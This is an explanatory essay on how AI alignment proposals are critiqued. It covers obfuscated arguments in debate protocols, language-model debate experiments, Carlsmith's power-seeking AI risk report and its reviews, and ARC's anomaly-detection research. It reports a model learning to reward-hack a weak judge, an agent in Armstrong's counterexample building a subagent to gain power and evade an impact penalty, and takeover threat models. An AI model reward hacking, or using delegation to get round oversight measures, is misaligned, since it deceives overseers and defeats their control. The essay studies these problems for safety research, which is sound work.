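They gave a recipe for making one. Suppose Alice has to defend a false conclusion *F*. She picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true.

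Alice can defend either claim in a similar way. To support a claim *X*, she picks a new statement *B* that is also 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- *B* implies *X*.
- If *B* implies *X*, then *X* is true.

If *X* is true, both claims are true. If *X* is false, exactly one of them is false, and again nobody knows which. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice's argument rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

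Bob can only guess which claim to dispute in each round, so he reaches the false claim with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The judge could instead check 20 of the 1,024 claims at random, but would find the false one only about 2% of the time.

In an honest debate, by comparison, Alice has a correct argument with 1,024 steps, and Bob is lying when he objects that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks 20 steps, all of them will be right, but the same would happen in 98% of the dishonest debates. So a judge who started out undecided should now be only 50.5% confident that Alice is honest. A very patient judge could check all 1,024 steps, but 40 rounds of splitting would produce about a trillion.

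Barnes and Christiano believed that people could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. This evidence relies on the researchers' own judgement, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

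They concluded that their earlier hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only the conclusions that the debaters can verify with that power. In complexity theory terms, the set of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which roughly contains questions whose "yes" answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check using some randomness.

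This would rule out much of what experts know. A physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet have no argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step.

### Could a search on paper have found it?

According to Barnes and Christiano, Irving and others had raised the general problem on paper several years earlier, when they pointed out that the best strategy might take too much computation. A breaker could have started from the theorem's assumption and asked what happens when the debaters are limited.

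Factoring gives a simple counterexample. RSA-2048 is an enormous number, and a debater can prove that it has prime factors without knowing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that no factor is below some number *X* and none is above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which.

The builder has a good reply, though, and Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof. The judge would then expect nobody to find the flaw in the dishonest argument, and would not count the failure to find it as evidence for the argument. If every obfuscated argument were as easy to recognise as this one, judges could refuse to accept them.

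The debates with people weakened this reply. In one, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could argue for a difference using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She couldn't find the mistake in that argument when she played the honest side, and nothing about it would have shown a judge that it was one of the bad ones.

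So a counterexample search could have found the problem, and one did find a general form of it. Under the worst-case standard, the builder would have had to revise the proposal in response to the factoring example, unless someone could show exactly how a judge would recognise such arguments. The human debates suggested that the problem was common in ordinary questions and hard to recognise, which nobody had established by written argument.

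### Protocols for limited debaters

Theorists then tried to prove results about debaters with realistic computing power. In the *doubly-efficient debate* protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. If a computation takes *T* steps and uses *S* memory, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps and the judge on the order of *S* log *T*. A person has to answer only a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. For a legal contract of any length, a person might have to judge only a few sentences.

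The main condition is that the debaters can write out the complete reasoning in a form that people could verify given enough time. They must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step. Bob can then go through all 1,024 claims in the example above and point out the false one to the judge. If the argument had a trillion steps, Alice would have to write out all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an expert who has good intuitions but no such argument.

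In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

This helps Bob against an obfuscated argument because he no longer has to find the flaw. When Alice claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*, he can give each claim a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't reliably show that one of his estimates is wrong. Two claims at 50% are not enough to support her conclusion.

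The theorem has two parts. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover wins against any estimator if the prover can split the problem into parts it can solve and if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly affect the conclusion.

An invented example shows why stability matters. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true, and a dishonest estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice may be unable to show that any of these numbers is too low, but together they give her conclusion a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. She could do better with an argument that still works when a few of its parts fail, such as one based on many overlapping tests of a piece of software.

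Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because an unstable argument loses whether or not it is correct. But some problems may have only unstable arguments, and nobody has proved that the questions people most want to ask have stable ones. The first part of the theorem also constructs the estimator for a prover whose strategy is fixed, by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. This doesn't show that ordinary training, in which both sides keep changing, would produce such an estimator.

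In an earlier preprint, the definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the main theorem was wrong. Three of the researchers found the error and changed the definition to use the probability of each claim taken separately.

Other theorists have since looked for ways to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols in which a single AI has to convince a judge who relies on human answers.

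### Language models as debaters and judges

Recent experiments with language models test the basic assumptions that a judge can recognise the better argument and that training rewards honesty. The debates last only a few turns, so the experiments don't test how well debate works with a huge tree of claims.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judges hadn't read. The judges did significantly better than under *consultancy*, where one adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. But the debaters could help simply by quoting the story. Quoting doesn't help a judge who can already see all the evidence but has trouble reasoning about it, which is closer to the situation the theorems describe.

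In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge all the information. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

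Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to treat the objection as testimony. The theorems assume that the judge does the final check correctly, but these judges often didn't do it at all. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

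They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the 2018 theorem, each additional statement lets the judge settle harder questions, but here a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Perhaps one objection was enough for these tasks, since a single input that produces the wrong output proves that a program is incorrect.

#### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words,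 and the person chose again.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate were statistically significant. However, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so comparing how much each group changed probably makes debate look better than it was. Even after the debates, a single judge did only about eight points better than a coin toss. Barnes and colleagues had wanted 90%, although their questions and debates were very different.

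Weaker language models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In groups of similar model judges, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. An earlier experiment on COVID-19 questions, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to model judges. Models that played people with particular beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

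Debate should also make it hard to argue for something false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support for this. The researchers recorded the models' beliefs before having them debate, and the models persuaded judges better when they defended their own views. But the questions were subjective, so the result only shows that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which may be false.

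#### Training a model to debate

The theorems describe what the best players would do, but we have to train models to find out whether they learn to play that way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

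They compared this with training in which the same judge rated Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob. Alice then learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of *reward hacking*. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but keeping accuracy steady matters more in practice, because developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily continue past the peak.

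This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The model could solve nearly two thirds of the problems at the start, so Bob was presumably beating many correct solutions. With that judge, making a false criticism was easier than refuting one, which is the opposite of what the 2018 proposal needs.

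Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw. The team doesn't yet have a less restrictive way to keep the game balanced.

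## How to get critics to find the flaw

Three of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate found the error in their own preprint, but authors often miss such errors because they reread an argument with the assumptions they had when they wrote it. So alignment researchers ask other people to check their arguments, mostly in writing, by inviting reviews, taking public comments or debating an opponent on the record. These critics act as the breaker, usually without agreed rules for winning.

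### Invited reviews

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, laid out an argument in a form that was easy to criticize. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for one kind of AI catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. *Timelines.* Developers will be able to build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works (65%).
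2. *Incentives.* They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. *Disempowerment.* This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
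6. *Catastrophe.* That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%.

Open Philanthropy then asked people with very different views to review the draft. Twelve of their reviews are public in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, some with Carlsmith's replies. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on shorter-term questions. The answers of three reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad, show how widely the critics disagreed.

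| | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

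The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. The bottom row alone doesn't show this, and makes them look like milder versions of Garfinkel. They expected people to build systems that were hard to align and then to stop those systems. Changing their minds would require arguments about correction after deployment, and more evidence about timelines would hardly matter.

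Several critics objected to the six-premise format itself, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability and often fail to imagine fully that all the earlier premises have come true. Someone who never goes above 90% on a premise can reach at most 53% with six premises, but 73% with three. The table gives some support to this worry, which is sometimes called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. Part of these gaps may be harmless, since the catastrophe could also happen when one of the premises is false, and the product of a group's median answers need not equal its median overall estimate.

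Carlsmith expected the objection. He thought very few premises could hide how many things have to go wrong, but he added an appendix that restated the argument with three. Nate Soares used that version in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Soares gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while Carlsmith's estimate for the same version was still about 5%. So the number of premises can't explain most of their disagreement.

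Carlsmith answered Soares line by line, so readers can see how he responded to each objection. Soares claimed that the abilities of a thinking system probably grow in jumps, and gave the example that someone who gets 90% of the way to understanding how to build a nanomachine does not get 90% of its impact. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. He was more convinced by Soares's example that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't. He also asked how Soares's numbers would change if advanced AI arrived only after 2070, and learned that they would improve a lot. This question is easy to ask any critic, and it helps show whether the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

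Soares also warned that he was using his own concept of a worrying AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition, which might explain some of their apparent disagreement. A reviewer who replaces an author's definition should say so.

The reviews changed the report less than one might expect. In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving a reason. Seven of the ten reviews public by then contained estimates below his original 5%. After the superforecasters' reviews in 2023, he moved somewhat in their direction. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-term questions. He also said he hadn't written down beforehand what he expected them to conclude.

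Anyone who organises written reviews should probably have the author predict the critics' answers in advance, so that the author can tell afterwards which ones were surprising. It also helps to ask every reviewer the same questions, to invite people who disagree with each other, and to list each change with the objection that prompted it. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the reviews found mistakes or only measured how much people disagree.

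### Public comments

Public comments cost less and can bring in people the author would not have thought to invite. Carlsmith also posted his draft on a public forum, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. One commenter complained that public writing made the risk sound too low, and recalled having written in 2017 that more than 80% of specialists put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. That claim was specific enough to check. Another reader doubted it and offered to bet, and the dispute led to a survey of researchers, published that June.

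The same thread shows how public comments can stay general. The first commenter thought the world simply looked headed for this catastrophe, and asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate above about 6%. Carlsmith replied that his range was 0.1% to 40%, and asked for specific scenarios his premises had left out. He doubted that people who strongly disagreed with his conclusion would accept his probabilities and reject only his method.

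A more technical case began with *attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner and colleagues had developed to stop an AI agent from becoming too powerful. An agent that gains power usually gets better at achieving many different goals. So the developers pick some goals unrelated to the agent's task and measure how well the agent could achieve them. They penalize any action that changes this ability compared with doing nothing.

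Stuart Armstrong described a small world in which this fails, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). A robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button at the end of a long corridor. If it enters one of the alcoves along the way, it permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere. The developers don't want it to gain this ability, so they base the penalty on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

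Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value for each turn the robot waits. The robot starts two moves from an alcove and would need a third turn to teleport, so the red button is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. One move closer, it would be worth 0.9², or 0.81. The robot would therefore be penalized for that step in proportion to the difference, 0.081. If the penalty has enough weight, the method works so far, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove, and never learns to teleport.

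Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from parts lying beside it. While it builds, it stays two moves from the alcove, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Afterwards it does nothing forever, which is never penalized. The second robot walks into the alcove, gains the power to teleport, and jumps onto the blue button. This is worthwhile whenever walking would take about three turns longer than building. The second robot is now very powerful, but this doesn't affect the penalty, which measures only the first robot.

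Armstrong's example is an effective counterexample because it is small and complete. A reader can follow every move, and a defender of the method has to say which one is impossible. The first commenter called the problem the primary remaining challenge in measuring impact. Others asked how the first robot gets the reward for something the second one does, and pointed out that Armstrong had given the first robot new abilities without saying so, such as issuing requests to the second. Their comments made the assumptions explicit but didn't refute the counterexample.

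In response to the comment, Turner changed the proposal to penalize the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal. He argued that Armstrong's trick worked only if the goals used in the penalty differed from the goal the agent was pursuing, and that in the new version they were the same. Another researcher then objected that the change left the proposal unable to prevent harmful side effects, even in principle, and that the new version had been tried only in one small grid world. Turner disputed the first point but accepted that nobody had thoroughly validated the new version.

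The thread also shows two weaknesses of public comments. The first is that a comment can identify a serious flaw and have little effect if nobody keeps track of it. One commenter noticed that Armstrong's objection sounded like one they had already made under an earlier post about the measure, and was told yes. The second is that authors may reject a valid objection because its first version was confusing. Armstrong worked out some of the key ideas while he was still posting, had to correct a summary of his argument written for a newsletter, and later rewrote the whole series as a single illustrated article because people hadn't understood it. When an objection is confusing, it is worth asking the critic for the smallest example that still fails.

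### Recorded exchanges

Opponents can also argue live and publish the transcript. Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture did this on Slack on 11 December 2022. Each sent a list of topics beforehand, and they started with those that accounted for most of Alfour's pessimism.

Christiano hoped that AI assistants could help people supervise more capable AI systems. In a simplified version of his approach, one AI proposes plans and a supervisor AI helps people evaluate them. Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge complex and dangerous plans, because nobody could safely train it on examples of them. Christiano asked why the AI proposing such plans would be able to handle them if the supervisor couldn't.

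Alfour had been picturing two separate systems, while Christiano had in mind a single model with two outputs, so that whatever the model learned for planning would also be available for supervision. The misunderstanding came out within one conversation because Christiano kept asking for the mechanism behind each failure. In a published review, Alfour might have spent pages attacking the wrong plan.

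Alfour then changed his objection, arguing that even a well-supervised AI might become part of a larger system of many models and tools that pursued aims nobody had chosen. Christiano compared this to passing the buck. If aligning an AI is hard because it will build another AI that is hard to align, somebody still has to say where the difficulty lies. But he agreed that when a model has even a notepad, some of its reasoning can happen outside the model, and that the usual technical tools would do little about the risk Alfour had described.

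Christiano and Alfour also compared forecasts of the share of AI companies' investment that would go to alignment. Christiano expected 5–50%, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano suspected that much of this gap came from what Alfour would count as real alignment work, which the two ranges alone would not have shown.

The published summary lists the main remaining disagreements and records no change to Christiano's plan. That list is the main product of such an exchange, and later critics can use it. A transcript is a poor test of who is right, because a quick reply can look better than it is. After the conversation, both sides should write out the disputed steps and check whether their answers are still consistent.

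### Practising on a tree of objections

John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind the resampling theorem, has taught this kind of criticism at MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. In his *alignment game tree* exercise, participants write down proposals, add objections beneath each one, and then add replies beneath the objections. They keep going until a branch has no answer. The SmartVault rounds can be written as part of such a tree:

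- **Proposal:** train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
  - **Objection:** the human simulator gives the same answers in training.
    - **Reply:** let a trusted operator label the videos with inside knowledge.
      - **Objection:** the reporter can imitate a better-informed human.
    - **Reply:** penalize reporters that take a long time to answer.
      - **Objection:** an honest answer may take a long time too.

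In a conversation, people tend to follow one branch and forget the others. The tree keeps them visible, so a participant can go back and try another reply. It also shows when the same objection comes up in different places, as imitation of the labellers does here.

The tree soon becomes too large to finish. With two objections to each proposal and two replies to each objection, one proposal leads to 64 patched versions after three rounds. Participants have to choose which branches to follow, and that choice depends on the judgement the exercise is supposed to develop. A branch may also go unanswered only because the group ran out of time.

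### How many planted errors reviewers find

None of these cases shows how often critics miss a flaw, because nobody knows how many flaws there were. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many reviewers reported.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Baxt and colleagues (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998) invented a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors, sent it to the 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and got 203 reviews back. Schroter and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008) gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major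 and five minor errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | about a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 major (29%) |

Reviewers missed most of the errors in all three experiments. In the one by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. The few who recommended accepting the manuscript had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% among those who recommended rejecting it.

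The obvious ways to improve peer review did little to help reviewers find errors. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses they found. Schroter and colleagues trained some of their reviewers in person or with a self-study package, but the training had only small effects. On the third paper, reviewers still found an average of three of the nine major errors. These results are a reason to be cautious about Wentworth's exercise, though it lasts longer and teaches a different skill.

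The numbers may understate how well the medical reviewers did, because a reviewer who finds two fatal errors has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. One fatal flaw is also enough to reject an alignment proposal. But the planted manuscripts contained many errors, which made it easier to find at least one. A reviewer with a 25% chance of noticing each of eight independent flaws has about a 90% chance of noticing at least one, but only a 25% chance if the manuscript has a single flaw. An alignment proposal that has already been through several rounds of criticism is probably closer to the single-flaw case.

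For the medical papers, the experimenters chose errors that experts already recognise, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and reviewers can look for those with a checklist. The flaw in an alignment argument, by contrast, may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Even after a critic describes it, people may disagree about whether it is a flaw, as they did about some of the prize contest's counterexamples. This suggests that critics of conceptual work miss more. But they often have weeks to think and can question the author, unlike the medical reviewers. So we can't assume that the 25–33% detection rate applies to alignment research, but it shows that careful experts can miss most of the errors in a short document in their own field.

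### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can read a paper any number of times, but their usefulness as critics depends on *recall*, the share of real errors they find, and *precision*, the share of their complaints that are correct. An AI that complained about every sentence would have perfect recall, but its precision would be too low for it to be useful.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested language models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (roughly 19), and 6.1% of its more than 300 complaints were correct. The true share of correct complaints may be somewhat higher, because the test counted a complaint as wrong if it identified a real error that nobody had yet acknowledged.

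Later in 2025, results improved for more clear-cut mistakes. *FLAWS*, by Xi and colleagues (2025), planted errors in research papers, and GPT-5 located 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-5 system search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. This check doesn't measure how many mistakes the system missed.

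These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. Claude Opus 5 refuted the conjecture about natural latents, but in that case the researcher could check the counterexample step by step. An AI reviewer is easiest to use where someone can quickly confirm its complaints, so it is sensible to ask for a specific failing case and ignore general doubts until the reviewer supplies one. An author learns much less when a reviewer finds nothing, especially if nobody has measured the reviewer's recall on similar arguments.

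### Why conceptual work is harder to check

In 2025 Carlsmith took up this problem while asking whether AI systems could safely do alignment research themselves. He distinguished kinds of research by how people can evaluate the results. Some tasks, such as making a model cheaper to train, have a score that goes up when the work is better. In ordinary science, people can test claims with experiments. He called work *conceptual research* when neither experiments nor formal methods help much in evaluating it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, although it was a huge conceptual advance, because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

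Carlsmith thought that people have a decent record of evaluating work in fields like biology and computer science, but a worse one in speculation about the future and in philosophy, which some alignment research resembles. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problems that hold up ordinary science, while those specific to alignment may get less attention. One commenter added that a mistake in making AI more capable eventually shows up in revenue or computing power, and developers can try again, but a mistake about alignment might not show up until it is too late to do so.

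Carlsmith still hoped that researchers could build an AI good enough at alignment research without first making major conceptual advances that no experiment can test.

The best reply was that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. A commenter had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain brain chemicals after their release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either measurement would give the same number. The commenter explained the discrepancy by saying that one measurement rested on a false assumption. It seems to have measured how soon the chemical leaves the gap between cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb it. Somebody has to think of this possibility before an experiment can test it. If science does depend on this kind of judgement, AI systems that are good at science will need some of it too, and companies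 will have a reason to develop it.

Carlsmith accepted much of this, but replied that his category was about how people evaluate an idea, regardless of the skill needed to come up with it. If someone proposes that two experiments measured different things, another experiment can probably settle whether they did. For many claims about how a future AI would reason, there is no experiment that could settle them.

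The commenter then raised a difficulty that applies to every kind of reviewer. People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen language models praise an argument without mentioning its central confusion. Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI wasn't deliberately hiding things, getting it to offer its best ideas would be about as hard in alignment as in other fields.

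Researchers could partly test this with the medical journals' method, by mixing a few arguments with known flaws in with new ones and counting how many of those flaws a reviewer finds. They could use the original proof of the resampling theorem, which has an error that four careful people missed, and the early SmartVault proposals, which have counterexamples. The test would work only with reviewers who hadn't already read about the flaws, which is hard to guarantee for an AI trained on much of the internet.

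## What happened when one institute used the method for five years

After the 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a long list of counterexamples and no scheme that survived them all. Its researchers turned to the more basic problem of finding out *why* a model produces a given output. A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers in training, but for different reasons. If researchers could write those reasons down in a form a computer can use, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart before their answers differ.

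### Estimates that can be revised

ARC calls such an account a *heuristic argument*. It estimates a quantity from the structure of the computation that produces it, assuming that two parts of the computation are unrelated until someone points out a connection. The estimate then changes, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later.

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around a billion, about 1 number in 20.7 is prime. If a number being prime had no bearing on whether the number 2 above it is prime, about 1 number in 429 would start a pair. But every prime above 2 is odd, so the number 2 above it is odd too. This doubles that number's chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1 in 215. Taking divisibility by 3 into account lowers it to 1 in 286, and the corrections for larger primes bring it to about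 1 in 325. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find the heuristic argument convincing.

ARC hoped to treat neural networks similarly. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that the argument might be as long as the network and just as hard to read, so an algorithm, not a person, would use it.

In the SmartVault, such an argument might explain why the predictor predicts a diamond in the training videos. In ordinary cases, the explanation would rely on the diamond staying where it is. If the predictor still predicts a diamond on video after some new plan, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for that prediction, the owners can reject the plan. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. A second use is *low probability estimation*, in which developers estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if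 it is too rare to show up in any test, and then train the model so that the estimate falls.

Anomaly detection is closer to the original problem, but ARC has made less progress on it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher could not say how anomaly detection would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Most of the work on it was on hold.

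### Fifteen months of the same argument

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked on these ideas at ARC for 15 months and left in January 2025. Later that year he published a series of critical posts, and described his time there in *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*. He had been sceptical from the beginning, but stayed at first because he thought that either his colleagues would convince him or he would show that the plan failed, which would free a group of smart people to do something else. Neither happened, and after half a year he could see that the arguments were going in circles.

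He spent most of his time asking Christiano and Mark Xu versions of three questions:

- **What does it mean to estimate a probability only as well as the model knows it?** Friends told Matolcsi that nobody could calculate how likely ChatGPT is to say a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning. ARC's answer was that the estimate only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. He couldn't explain what that meant.
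- **How would anomaly detection cope with an AI that builds a robot to tamper with the cameras?** ARC had hoped to recognise tampering because it is fragile, so that leaving out some of the AI's actions would produce an inconsistent picture. A second robot could carry out the whole job, much as in Armstrong's corridor. ARC then proposed leaving out parts of the explanation instead of actions, in a way that would carry over to anything the AI delegated. Matolcsi couldn't explain this either.
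- **What kind of object is a heuristic argument, and when has it explained something?**

Christiano and Xu always answered, and their answers sounded convincing enough that he usually had no reply. When he thought the answers through afterwards, he found he had not understood them, and by the time he wrote the post he could not reproduce them. He couldn't tell whether he was failing to follow sound arguments or listening to the "elaborate self-delusions" of people who argued better than he did.

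A colleague disagreed with Matolcsi's claim that he must have missed something basic if the plan was sound. The colleague thought the objections were several layers deep in a tree of arguments, and that the two sides had gone deeper still in discussion. The colleague took no position on whether the objections were fatal, and said that finding out would require examining the finer details. Matolcsi replied that when he described the work to friends who knew nothing about it, they usually reached one of the three questions within minutes.

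Matolcsi found his colleagues at ARC kind and receptive to his doubts, and ARC recommended his critical posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans. So a lack of openness doesn't explain why the argument lasted so long.

A more plausible reason is that the breaker had nothing definite to attack. To describe a case in which an explanation misses some tampering, Matolcsi needed to know what counted as an explanation, and that was one of his questions. Whoever answered him could adjust the idea slightly each time, so he could never show that it had failed. The 2021 rules covered this situation, because Christiano and colleagues had said they would count an idea as a failure if they couldn't make it precise. But the people who had the idea also decided whether it was precise enough, or soon would be.

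The discussion did settle some points, including one about facts that a model learns from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. Matolcsi asked how ARC would accept such facts as given without also accepting "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what ARC wanted to explain. A researcher still at ARC first suggested that a more limited version of the plan could avoid the problem. After discussing it with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right and that any realistic application would have to deal with the problem.

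Christiano returned to Matolcsi's posts in 2026 and wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of his questions. He also acknowledged that in 2025 ARC had not really had a clear view of how to decide which facts deserve the effort of an explanation, which was one of those questions. If so, Matolcsi had difficulty with it because his colleagues had no settled answer, not because he failed to understand them. Fifteen months of conversation had not made this clear to him. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

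### Claims that someone else can check

ARC's early work was also hard for outsiders to test. A visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) thought eliciting latent knowledge made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. During 2025 ARC reorganised its research around claims that a proof or measurement could settle.

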